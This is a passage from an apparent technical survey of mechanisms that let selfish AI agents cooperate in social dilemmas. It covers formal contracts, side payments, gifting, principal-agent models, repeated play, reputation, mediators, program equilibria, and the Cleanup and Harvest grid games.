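| **Proposer defects** | 2.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 |

Cooperating is still better by 0.5 for both. The proposer gets 3, and the responder gets 1, just as it would after a veto.

In longer games, a deviation can bring rewards for many steps, so the fine has to exceed everything an agent could gain from it. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 3, γ is 0.9, and the agents settle the fees at the start. No agent can then collect more than 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 over the whole game, so a fine above 30 is enough to deter any deviation. The deviator must also be identifiable, and the contract must fine only that agent. Following the plan is then each agent's best choice whatever the others do, and it is the only equilibrium once they have accepted the contract.

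In equilibrium, the proposer will choose a contract of this kind. By lowering the fees slightly, it can give every responder a little more than vⱼ, so that each strictly prefers to accept, and still get as close to its limit as it likes. If an equilibrium gave the proposer less than the limit, it could do better by proposing a contract with these slightly lower fees, so in equilibrium it must get the full amount. That is possible only if welfare is W* and each responder gets exactly vⱼ.

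A responder offered exactly vⱼ is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, but in equilibrium it must accept whenever a contract would raise welfare. If it rejected, the proposer would have no best offer, because any offer above vⱼ could be lowered slightly and still be accepted.

### Who gets the gain

The proposer takes the whole gain because it makes a single offer and a responder's only alternative is to have no contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, the contract raises total welfare from 2 to 4, but the responder still gets 1. The theorem guarantees the highest total welfare but not an equal split.

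Both agents got 2 under the fine because there was no fee. If contracts may contain fines but no fees, a selfish proposer has no way to claim more. Choosing the proposer by a coin toss would also give the agents equal expected payoffs, (3 + 1)/2 = 2 each. Someone other than the proposer has to set either rule.

Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the guarantee can fail when there is a second proposer. In the prisoner's dilemma, one way this could happen is through incompatible demands. Suppose both agents simultaneously announce the payoff they insist on, and a contract takes effect only if the demands add up to 4 or less. If both insist on 3, there is no contract and each gets 1. To get a deal, an agent would have to lower its demand to 1, which is what it gets anyway. Neither gains by lowering its demand alone, so the failure to agree is an equilibrium.

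With several responders, the order of voting can also matter. If two responders vote at the same time and both reject, neither can get the contract accepted by changing only its own vote, so they can be stuck rejecting a contract that would benefit them both. Voting in turn removes this problem because, if the others have accepted, the last responder will accept any contract that benefits it, and earlier voters can expect this.

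### Rich contracts and visible deviations

A set of contracts that is too small may contain nothing useful. If the largest fine available in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.5, a lone defector still gets 2.5, and both agents defect. But a large set is hard to search. If a lake has 100 possible levels of fish and five villagers each choose among 10 sizes of catch, there are 100 × 10⁵, or ten million, combinations of state and joint action. A fully general contract must specify four payments for each combination (the fifth follows from the zero-sum rule), which makes 40 million numbers.

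*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, examines this trade-off. It adds a proof that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare, even when agents observe only part of the state. The argument about the proposer suggests why. If the responders get no more than their veto payoffs, any extra welfare goes to the proposer, who will use a better contract when one becomes available. A designer can choose the set of contracts by weighing the welfare it allows against the difficulty of searching it. Haupt and colleagues try to reduce that difficulty with a training method called MOCA.

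Partial observability weakens the guarantee. A richer set of contracts is better, but even its best contract may fall short of the optimum, because payments can depend only on what somebody observes. Suppose an outsider in the prisoner's dilemma detects a defection with probability q and wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability e, and an accused agent pays a fine f. Defecting then raises the expected fine by (q − e)f, so cooperation dominates if f is above 1/(q − e). With q at 0.9 and e at 0.1, the fine must exceed 1.25. If the outsider catches only one defection in ten and never accuses a cooperator, the fine must exceed 10. If accusations are unrelated to what the agents did, q equals e and no fine can make cooperation dominant.

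Wrong accusations do not lower total welfare here, because the fine one agent pays goes to the other. But they add risk, and although an agent that maximises expected reward ignores risk, its principal may care about it.

In the two-player game, a contract cannot deter both agents from defecting if its payments depend on whether somebody defected but not on who did. Suppose the contract depends only on total welfare, which is 4 if both cooperate and 3 if one defects. It moves t from A to B when the total is 3 and u when the total is 4. For neither agent to gain by defecting alone, we need 3 − t ≤ 2 − u for A and 3 + t ≤ 2 + u for B. Adding the two conditions gives 6 ≤ 4, which is impossible. A zero-sum contract cannot fine both agents at once, so any payment that deters one from defecting gives the other more reason to defect.

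### Reward that can change hands

The theorem also relies on reward passing from one agent to another without loss. An example from *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows why. Two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get 0 each. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 loses 3. If they choose differently, each loses 2. Player 2 is better off with A whatever player 1 does, so both choose A, although total welfare would be 7 if both chose B. Player 1 can solve this by paying player 2 to choose B. A payment of 6, for instance, leaves player 1 with 4 and player 2 with 3.

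Now suppose that four fifths of every payment is lost, either to fees or because the recipient has little use for what the payer can offer. Player 1 would have to pay 15 to cover player 2's loss of 3, which is more than the 10 player 1 would gain, so they would stay with A.

Fines are less sensitive to such losses, because a fine deters by what it takes from the payer. Even if the recipient got nothing, a fine of 1.5 would still make cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma. But the payer must have enough to lose, so a fine of 1.5 is not a credible threat to an agent whose total funds are worth 0.8 to it.

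### Why an agent cannot break the contract

An agent under a formal contract cannot refuse to pay a fine, as a party to an ordinary contract can. The contract forbids no action, so the agent is free to defect, but the fine is included in its reward for defecting. In a simulation, the program that calculates rewards adds the transfers, and paying is not one of the agent's actions. Christoffersen's 2024 thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, describes such a contract as a binding change to all the agents' objective functions and adds that agents need software infrastructure that lets them commit to it in advance.

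This is a strong assumption in a real system, where somebody has to hold the money. If the agents in the prisoner's dilemma sign the contract with the fee, the responder may owe 2.5, so a third party would have to hold at least that much before the game starts. A deposit to cover the fine of 30 in the longer game would tie up ten times the largest single-step reward, even if nobody ever deviates. The operator also must not be able to recover the deposit by shutting the agent down or replacing it with a copy under another name.

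The system needs a record of actions that the agents cannot falsify and that leaves no dispute about how the contract's terms apply. At the lake, that means measuring both the catch and the fish that remain. When the terms are vague, a person or a program has to interpret them, and the outcome depends on that judgement and the law behind it.

The payments must also matter to the agent. During reinforcement learning, a transfer changes the reward that the algorithm maximises. After training, the agent follows a policy, and taking money from its principal's account affects that policy only if the agent's training or instructions make it consider the account. An agent that ignores the account will defect and leave its principal to pay the fine.

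### Gifts

Gifting is a simpler mechanism that lets an agent give away part of its reward along with its ordinary move. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) proved that gifting does not change the pure equilibria of a one-shot game (those in which no agent randomises). A gift reduces the giver's reward by the same amount whatever the others do, so giving nothing is always better. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents still defect and neither gives anything.

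Unlike a contract payment, a gift is unconditional. A payment of 1.5 for cooperating would change the partner's choice, while a gift of 1.5 that arrives whatever the partner does makes it richer without changing its choice.

Wang and colleagues were more interested in games that already have a good equilibrium. In their Stag Hunt, two agents get 2 each if they hunt together, and an agent that forages gets 1. An agent that hunts alone gets a penalty of −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version of the game. Hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria. With a penalty of −6, an agent should hunt only if it thinks the probability p that its partner will hunt is above 7/8, because 2p − 6(1 − p) has to exceed 1.

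They modelled learning as a dynamical system and found that gifting widens the range of starting points from which agents end up hunting together. They attribute this to gifts lowering the risk of hunting early in training. The gift does not depend on the recipient's move, so it adds no reason for the recipient to hunt in that round, and any benefit must come from its effect on learning. Agents stop giving gifts once they settle on an equilibrium. If the game is repeated, gifting can add new equilibria, because an agent can make its next move depend on whether it received a gift.

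### Promises that bind only one side

Economists studied conditional payments between players long before anyone applied them to learning agents. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) lets each player make binding offers such as "if these actions are played, I will pay you this much". Both players announce their offers at the same time, then play the game. An offer doesn't need the other player's consent, but the recipient can cancel it by promising to return the money.

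It seems that two rational players should use such offers to reach the best joint outcome. Jackson and Wilkie showed that they often do not, even with full information and perfect enforcement. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma about contributing to a public good:

| | Partner contributes | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Player contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Player does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

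If each player promised the other 2 for contributing, mutual contribution would be an equilibrium. But a player can do better by instead promising its partner slightly more than 1 for each contribution either of them makes. The partner then contributes, while the player contributes nothing and gets almost 4 − 1 = 3, which is more than the 2 it would get from mutual contribution. The promises that support mutual contribution are therefore not an equilibrium.

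Jackson and Wilkie define a player's "solo payoff" as the most it could secure if it alone made offers. With two players, an outcome can survive only if it gives each of them at least its solo payoff. Here each solo payoff is 3, so the two payoffs would have to total at least 6, but the game never produces more than 4.

The running example passes the test. If an agent pays its partner to cooperate and defects itself, welfare is 3, and the partner must get at least the 1 it could have by defecting. That leaves at most 2 for the agent, which is no more than it gets from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation therefore becomes an equilibrium if each agent promises to pay 1 when it defects against a cooperator. The public goods game is also a prisoner's dilemma and differs only in the sizes of its payoffs, but there the partner can secure only 0 by refusing, so exploiting it is more profitable.

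Side payments between competing firms give similarly mixed results. Two firms that compete on price can use them to support the monopoly price, but firms that choose quantities, as in the Cournot model, cannot use them to support the output that maximises their joint profit. In Jackson and Wilkie's version, that profit is a²/4, where a measures the size of the market. This is less than the sum of the solo payoffs, which is at least 2a²/5. A formal contract with a single proposer would help such firms to collude.

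A third player makes cooperation much easier to support. Suppose a player promises to pay each of the others a large sum M if it defects. A single partner can undo this commitment by promising to hand M back, but if there are two partners, either would have to hand back 2M after receiving only M. Jackson and Wilkie proved that three or more players can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium of the original game. The third player only needs to hold a deposit, so two players can achieve the same result with an escrow agent.

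Letting players take turns making offers may also help. *Alternate contracts for side payments* found that, with two players, alternating offers support more efficient outcomes of a certain type than simultaneous offers do. Jackson and Wilkie had thought the timing would make little difference, since each player could still insist on its solo payoff.

These results show that formal contracting assumes that nothing binds until everyone has accepted the contract, and that nobody makes further promises afterwards. Jackson and Wilkie warn that, after two players have signed an agreement, either may want to make a new one-sided offer that undoes part of it. They suggest a clause that rules out all other contracts between the parties. Outsiders can also undermine a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma with a fine of 1.5, if a third party offers an agent a payment of 1 to defect, the agent's payoff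 from defecting against a cooperator rises from 1.5 to 2.5, and the agent defects even if the original contract is enforced.

### Committing in small steps

Geffner and colleagues looked for rules that keep one-sided payments but stop players from using them against each other. Their example of the danger is a variant of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only player 1 swerves, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If only player 2 swerves, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 0. Each gets 0 if both swerve and loses 10 if neither does. Suppose player 1 promises player 2 a payment of 20 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. Player 1 now does better by going straight whatever player 2 does, so player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, while total welfare falls from 3 to 2.

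A vote after the promises are made would prevent this if any player could use it to cancel all of them and return to the original game. Geffner and colleagues consider such a power unrealistic because it lets players void contracts that already bind others. Formal contracting avoids that objection by holding the vote before any contract binds.

They instead limit the size of each promise. In every round, each player may promise at most a small amount δ for each outcome, either to other players or as money to be destroyed. The players then vote on whether to continue. If anyone refuses, the promise phase ends and the players play the game with all the promises made so far in force.

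Suppose the limit is 1 in the game with actions A and B. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises player 2 an additional 1 if both choose B. This changes the payoffs of that outcome from 10 and −3 to 4 and 3, and both players then choose B. If either departs from this sequence, the other ends the phase, and both choose A and get 0. The limit keeps this threat credible because any single round of promises is too small to remove the equilibrium in which both choose A.

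Geffner and colleagues proved that this works in any finite game if it starts from a Nash equilibrium that survives small changes in payoffs. For any division of the maximum welfare that gives each player more than that equilibrium does, there is some δ for which a subgame-perfect equilibrium produces it. Mutual defection in the running example survives such changes, so the agents could divide the total of 4 in any way that gives each more than 1.

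The condition about small changes is necessary. In one example, two players get 5 each in the original equilibrium and could get 6 each by cooperating. But player 2 is indifferent between two of its actions in that equilibrium, so player 1 can destroy the equilibrium with a tiny promise. Player 1 then secures at least 9 for itself and leaves player 2 with about 2.

Even if players cannot pay each other and can only destroy their own reward in certain outcomes, they can still reach any outcome that is better for all of them than the starting equilibrium. They do this by gradually making the alternatives unattractive. Without transfers, however, they cannot compensate a player that the best joint outcome leaves worse off, such as player 2 when both choose B.

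Formal contracting gives a more certain outcome than small steps, but a less fair one. Because only one agent proposes, there is only one possible division of welfare, 3 and 1 in the running example. Small steps allow many divisions, including 2 and 2, but the agents have to settle on one. They may also end the phase at once without making any promises and then defect, which is still an equilibrium when δ is small. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not guarantee that players will reach a good equilibrium. They suggest a default, such as an equal split of the gain, and argue that rational players tend to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone.

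### Promising actions or sharing rewards

Agents could also bind themselves to actions instead of payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, both would agree to cooperate and lose the ability to defect. This kind of contract needs no money, but it requires control over the agents' moves. It fails in the game with actions A and B, because player 2 would not agree to choose B without compensation.

A full agreement on actions also has to specify what each agent will do in every state. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider this burdensome, and point out that contracts with payments for individual actions have the same drawback. They propose that agents agree once, before the game, to exchange fixed proportions of all their future rewards. Each agent still maximises the reward it has after the exchange, but part of that reward now comes from the other agents' rewards.

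Suppose that each agent in the prisoner's dilemma keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to its partner. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1, so it loses s, and raises its partner's reward by 2, so it gains 2(1 − s). Cooperation is at least as good as defection when s is no more than 2/3, so the agents have to exchange at least a third of their rewards. At s = 2/3, an agent counts its partner's reward half as much as its own, which is the same threshold of w = 1/2 as for agents with a built-in concern for others. The contract therefore has the same effect as that built-in goal, although the agents remain selfish.

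Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their rewards that agents can keep. They found that it can differ greatly between games that look alike. In one game, each cooperator gives up 1 so that every other player gets 2. If players divide the rewards they give away equally among the others, they can keep 2/3, however many players there are. In a public goods game with a doubled pot, two players can keep everything, but ten can keep only a fifth.

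Players don't all have to exchange the same proportions of their rewards with everyone. Willis and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the smallest set of transfers that makes cooperation a dominant strategy. In some games, a suitable pattern of transfers keeps the required amount from growing with the number of players, but in others, large groups have to share almost all their rewards.

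If agents exchange shares of their rewards, they don't need a record of individual actions, but somebody has to verify the rewards. An agent that can hide part of its reward keeps all of what it hides, so this method works better for income that passes through a shared account than for benefits that only the principal can see.

### Payments from outside

In the contracts discussed so far, the agents themselves provided the money. In the principal-agent models of economics, a principal pays an agent to do something the principal values. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) extended these models to decisions over many steps. The principal cannot see the agent's action, so it pays according to the outcome. Payments can never be negative, a condition economists call limited liability, so the principal can offer a bonus but cannot impose a fine.

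One step of an example from Ivanov and colleagues shows how limited liability reduces the principal's payoff. The agent can make an effort that costs it 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.9, or make no effort and succeed with probability 0.1. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal. The agent makes the effort if the bonus b for success satisfies 0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b, so b must be at least 1. With a bonus of 1, the principal's expected payoff is 0.5 and the agent's is 0.1. Without limited liability, the principal could charge the agent that 0.1 in advance, as a proposer would with a fee.

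The principal may therefore prefer an outcome with lower welfare. If success were worth only 1.1 to it, total welfare would be 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19 with effort and 0.11 without. But the principal would keep only 0.09 after paying the bonus, so it would offer no bonus and keep 0.11.

Ivanov and colleagues find the equilibrium by calculating the agent's best response to the current payments, then the principal's best payments given that response, and repeating. They prove that this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds for an interaction of T steps. In social dilemmas with several agents, their principal is an outsider that tries to maximise the agents' welfare while paying as little as possible.

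Such an outsider would have to pay each agent 1 to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. That costs 2 per round and raises the agents' welfare by 2, so the outsider breaks even. A formal contract achieves the same cooperation without a subsidy, because the agents can fine each other.

An outsider can do much better when cooperation is already an equilibrium and the agents merely fear that others will not join in. In the Stag Hunt with a penalty of −6, the outsider can promise slightly more than 7 to any agent that hunts alone. Hunting then has a higher payoff than foraging, whatever the partner does, so both agents hunt and the outsider pays nothing. Geffner and colleagues trace this use of promises to Monderer and Tennenholtz's work on k-implementation. The outsider must still be able to pay the promised amount, or the agents will not believe the promise.

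Better information can also reduce the cost of paying for hidden effort. In *Contracts with Cooperating Principals*, Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026) study several principals who employ the same agent, such as departments that share one web services provider. Earlier research showed that if an agent has n possible actions, welfare can be up to n times what a single principal can keep. When principals share their outcomes and pay jointly, even two identical principals can close almost all of that gap in some cases. Enough identical principals can obtain nearly the full welfare in every case, because many outcomes reveal the agent's effort much more reliably than one does. If the principals' tasks differ, however, finding the best joint contract is NP-hard, even with three actions and three outcomes for each principal, so probably no efficient method can always find it.

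## Repeated play, reputation, mediators and readable programs, in theory

A contract needs reward that can pass from one agent to another. Selfish agents can also rationally cooperate without payments if they expect to meet again, if future partners will learn how they behaved, if a third party can choose actions for them, or if they can read each other's code.

### Playing again

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ that they play another. Both cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. While both keep to this rule, each can expect a total of

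2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

An agent that defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. At δ = 1/2, an agent can expect one later round on average, so the gain equals the expected loss. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7.

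For repeated play to sustain cooperation, the agents must not know which round is the last. If they know that the game ends after round ten, neither can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both defect. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of mechanisms for language-model agents, therefore defines repeated play by the chance of another round.

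Under permanent retaliation, a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good. If each agent defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, is milder. In this game it is a Nash equilibrium at the same threshold of δ = 1/2, but above that threshold its threat to retaliate is not credible, because an agent does better by forgiving a lone defection. If both agents keep playing tit for tat after a lone defection, they take turns defecting. At δ = 0.8, that is worth about 8.3 to the agent that retaliates first, while forgiving the defection is worth 10.

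### Reputation among strangers

Agents that change partners every round cannot punish a defector themselves, but the defector's later partners can if they see a record of past behaviour. A first-order record shows only what an agent did. Suppose everyone cooperates with agents whose record is clean and defects against the rest. A defector then loses 1 in every later round, as before, so cooperation seems to need the same δ of at least 1/2.

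Suppose an agent with a clean record meets a known defector, and δ is 0.8, so the agent can expect four more rounds. If it punishes the defector by defecting, it gets 1 now, but it loses its clean record and gets 1 in each later round, for a total of 5. If it cooperates, it gets 0 now and 2 in each later round, for a total of 8. A selfish agent therefore cooperates, so the threat of punishment is not credible. This is why Tewolde and colleagues prove only a Nash equilibrium for first-order records.

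A higher-order record also includes whom the agent was dealing with and what that partner had done before, so others can judge whether a punishment was justified. Under the "standing" norm, every agent starts as good and becomes bad if it fails to cooperate with a good partner. Defecting against a bad partner does not count against it. Punishing is now worth 1 + 8 = 9 and sparing the defector is worth 0 + 8 = 8, so the threat to punish is credible.

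In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent will punish a defector as long as doing so doesn't harm its own reputation, because defecting also increases its reward in the short run. This protection isn't enough when punishing reduces the agent's own reward. In the earlier example, where an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to destroy 2 of its partner's, a selfish agent will punish only if sparing a defector would damage its own reputation. Otherwise each agent leaves the punishing to others.

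The standing norm requires a lot of information, because to judge one encounter, an observer must know whether each party was good at the time, which depends on their earlier encounters, and so on. In a large population, judging one agent after ten rounds can involve 1,023 past encounters. A central register of who is good would avoid this, but somebody would have to maintain it and settle disputes.

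The norm also becomes harder to sustain as more agents turn bad, since a good reputation is useful only with good partners. δ must be at least 2/3 if half the population is good, and at least 4/5 if a quarter is. Researchers disagree about whether records should include higher-order information. Tewolde and colleagues note that first-order rules seem to describe human behaviour better.

### Delegating to a mediator

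A mediator can produce cooperation in a single encounter. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, describes one that announces the following plan for the prisoner's dilemma. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that agent. Either agent may still play for itself. With the payoffs used here, the game becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
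|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating earns as much as defecting if the partner plays for itself, and 1 more if the partner delegates. It also earns more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than another choice and sometimes better. The agents have to trust the mediator to follow its plan, but they don't have to trust each other, because the mediator defects for an agent that delegates alone. A third party that only recommended cooperation would change nothing, since each agent could agree and then defect.

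In larger groups, agents can have a reason not to delegate to the mediator. Suppose three agents play a game in which each cooperator gives up 1 so that each of the others gets 2. If all three delegate and the mediator cooperates for them, each gets 3. If one stays out and defects, a mediator that does the best it can for its two remaining clients still has them cooperate, because they get 1 each that way and 0 if both defect. The outsider then gets 4, which is more than the 3 it would get by delegating.

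Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) ran into this problem in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* when they trained mediators to maximise welfare. They added constraints that push the mediator towards plans that agents have an incentive to join. They also let agents delegate for several steps at a time, which gives the mediator more control over a long game.

The mediator in the three-agent game could announce that it will defect for its clients whenever anyone stays out. The outsider would then get 0, so all three would delegate. But if one stayed out anyway, perhaps through a fault, the two clients would each forgo a payoff of 1. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) illustrates this problem with agents booking restaurants. A punishing mediator sends all its clients to the restaurant that the outsider chose, which makes the evening worse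 for them too.

Mediators can also deter groups from leaving together. In symmetric games, all agents have the same options and payoffs. Tennenholtz reports that a mediator in such a game can achieve the highest total payoff with a plan that no group of up to k agents would want to leave, provided that k! divides the number of agents. The result therefore covers pairs when the number of agents is even, and groups of up to three when it is a multiple of six. For other numbers, whether such a plan exists depends on the game.

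### Programs that read each other

Software agents, unlike people, can show each other how they make decisions. In a program game, each player submits a program to play for it, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing a move. Game theorists call a Nash equilibrium of this game a program equilibrium.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

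Programs that compare text can support many other outcomes too. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites Tennenholtz's 2004 proof that the players can reach any payoffs their strategies can produce, as long as each gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. One program could cooperate 60% of the time while the other always cooperates, for average payoffs of 2.4 and 1.2. The second player has no reason to switch programs, because any other program would earn it at most 1.

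Comparing text is brittle, because two programs that behave identically can be written differently. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that an extra comment in one program is enough to make both defect. The same happens if one programmer uses Python and the other C++. Players would have to agree in advance on the exact text, which is hard for companies that develop their agents separately.

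*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. The program cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Differences in comments and spacing no longer matter, because they do not affect what the partner does. If the proof system proves only true statements, a defector cannot exploit the program.

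Two such programs cooperate, although it looks as if both would defect, each waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. To see why the programs cooperate, let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P had a proof, each program would find a proof that its partner cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. The proof system can check this reasoning, so it can prove that P is true if P is provable. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. P therefore has a proof, and both programs find it.

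The outcome depends on which proof the programs search for. If each program instead defects when it finds a proof that its partner defects, and cooperates otherwise, the same argument shows that both defect.

No real program can search for a proof forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and showed that the programs still cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

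A program can also simulate its partner. If two programs each ran the other and copied its move, the simulations would never end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its partner playing against it and copies the partner's move. Two such programs may simulate each other many levels deep, but eventually one cooperates without simulating, and every program above it copies that move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, with each simulation serving as the previous round.

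A partner that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2ε on average. It would get 2 by cooperating, so ε must be at most 1/2 to remove the gain from defecting. The simulating program gets 1 − ε on average against a defector, so it does better with a smaller ε, but a smaller ε also makes the chain of simulations longer. The chain contains 1/ε programs on average, which is 10 when ε is 0.1 and 100 when ε is 0.01.

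With three players, each program has two others to simulate. At ε = 0.1, each simulation would start 1.8 more on average, so the number of simulations could grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how deep the simulations go, so they all stop. They also proved that simulation without shared random numbers cannot support every outcome that text comparison can.

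*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proved that the proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. The text-comparing program defects against all of them.

Many current agents are large neural networks, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. Simulating the network only requires running it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents write their policies as ordinary source code and use language models to read each other's. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that in more than 85% of cases, the best models could predict from a program's code whether it would keep cooperating with a cooperator.

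A reader can make mistakes and still support cooperation. Suppose it predicts any program's move correctly with probability q, and cooperates only if it expects cooperation. A cooperating program then gets 2q on average and a defecting one gets 3 − 2q, so cooperating does at least as well as defecting if q is at least 3/4. This assumes that defectors are no harder to recognise than cooperators, although defectors have an incentive to write misleading code.

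### A theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. If a one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that gives every player strictly more, the players can get the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under each mechanism. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation needs complete higher-order records. If the records cover only a limited number of past rounds, the proof establishes only a Nash equilibrium.

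In each proof, the players aim for the better outcome and fall back on the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate and fall back on defection. In the proof for contracts, each cooperator collects a fixed sum from every other player. If that sum is 1.5, the payoffs are the same as with the fine of 1.5 in the earlier example.

The theorem requires the better outcome to benefit everyone, so it does not apply to the earlier game with actions A and B, where player 2 loses if both choose B. Without compensation, player 2 would not choose B for the sake of its reputation or future rounds of the same game.

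The theorem also does not rule out universal defection, which remains subgame-perfect in a social dilemma under all four mechanisms. An agent that delegates alone still gets a payoff of 1, and a contract that only one agent accepts does not take effect. Program games have the same problem, because no program can get more than 1 against a program that always defects. The formal contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues rule out universal defection, but they allow a single proposer to take the whole gain.

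How easily agents escape the bad equilibrium depends on the mechanism. In repeated play with δ = 0.8, suppose an agent thinks its partner either follows the rule of permanent retaliation or always defects. Cooperating in the first round is worthwhile only if the agent puts the probability that its partner follows the retaliation rule at 1/4 or higher. With a mediator, delegating is better than defecting if there is any chance that the partner will delegate.

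### What each mechanism needs

| Mechanism | Requirements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | The same partner, probably again | A known last round |
| Reputation | Lasting identities and shared records | Cheap new identities and false reports |
| Mediator | A trusted third party that controls delegated moves | Outsiders that profit from others' cooperation |
| Readable programs | Disclosed code, and assurance that the agent runs it | Secrecy and misleading code |

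Repeated play and reputation deter defection only if an agent cannot easily discard its record. Suppose an agent with a bad reputation can buy a new identity that starts with a good one. At δ = 0.8, the new identity must cost at least 1.25 to deter defection, because the agent gains 1 by defecting and pays for the identity only if there is another round. Restarting an agent under a new name costs far less, so someone has to tie each identity to a deposit or to a principal that is harder to replace.

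Mediators and readable programs can work between strangers that meet only once. The mediator needs the power to make the agents' moves, which is easier to arrange on a trading platform than between companies that run their own systems. Readable programs need no third party to make decisions, but the programs' owners may not want to disclose them. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, that trading firms keep their algorithms secret because one trader's gain is usually another's loss. He thought disclosure more plausible for something like a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities. Disclosure is harder for a buyer's agent, because code that shows the agent will cooperate may also reveal the highest price it would pay.

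## Simulations with small trained agents

Researchers usually test learning agents on social dilemmas in small video games played on a grid. They have tried both built-in goals and contracts in two of these games, Cleanup and Harvest, so the two approaches can be compared on similar problems.

### Cleanup and Harvest

In Cleanup, agents collect apples from a field and earn a reward of 1 for each. Waste builds up in a river in another part of the map, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. Above a certain level, none grow at all. Each episode starts just above that level, so somebody has to clean the river before anybody can collect an apple. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river cannot pick apples. Each agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if they all stay there, none of them earns anything.

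In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, and faster when more are nearby. In the version that Hughes and colleagues used, an empty spot with at least three apples nearby has a 5% chance of growing a new one at each step, so it refills after 20 steps on average. With two apples nearby it takes 50 steps, and with one it takes 200. With none, the spot stays empty for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. An agent gains by taking the last apples in a patch before another agent does, but the whole group then loses the patch.

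Agents cooperate in Cleanup by doing work that earns them no reward, and in Harvest by limiting how much they harvest. In both games, agents can also punish each other with a beam that reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Each agent sees only the part of the map around it.

Neither game has an action called "cooperate", so Hughes and colleagues had to check that the games were social dilemmas. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperators by stopping them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents defectors by taking away their ability to clean, and made the others cooperators by giving them a small share in the group's reward. They compared what cooperators and defectors earned in groups with different numbers of cooperators. Groups of cooperators did better than groups of defectors, but individual agents could still gain by defecting.

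### Guilt and envy

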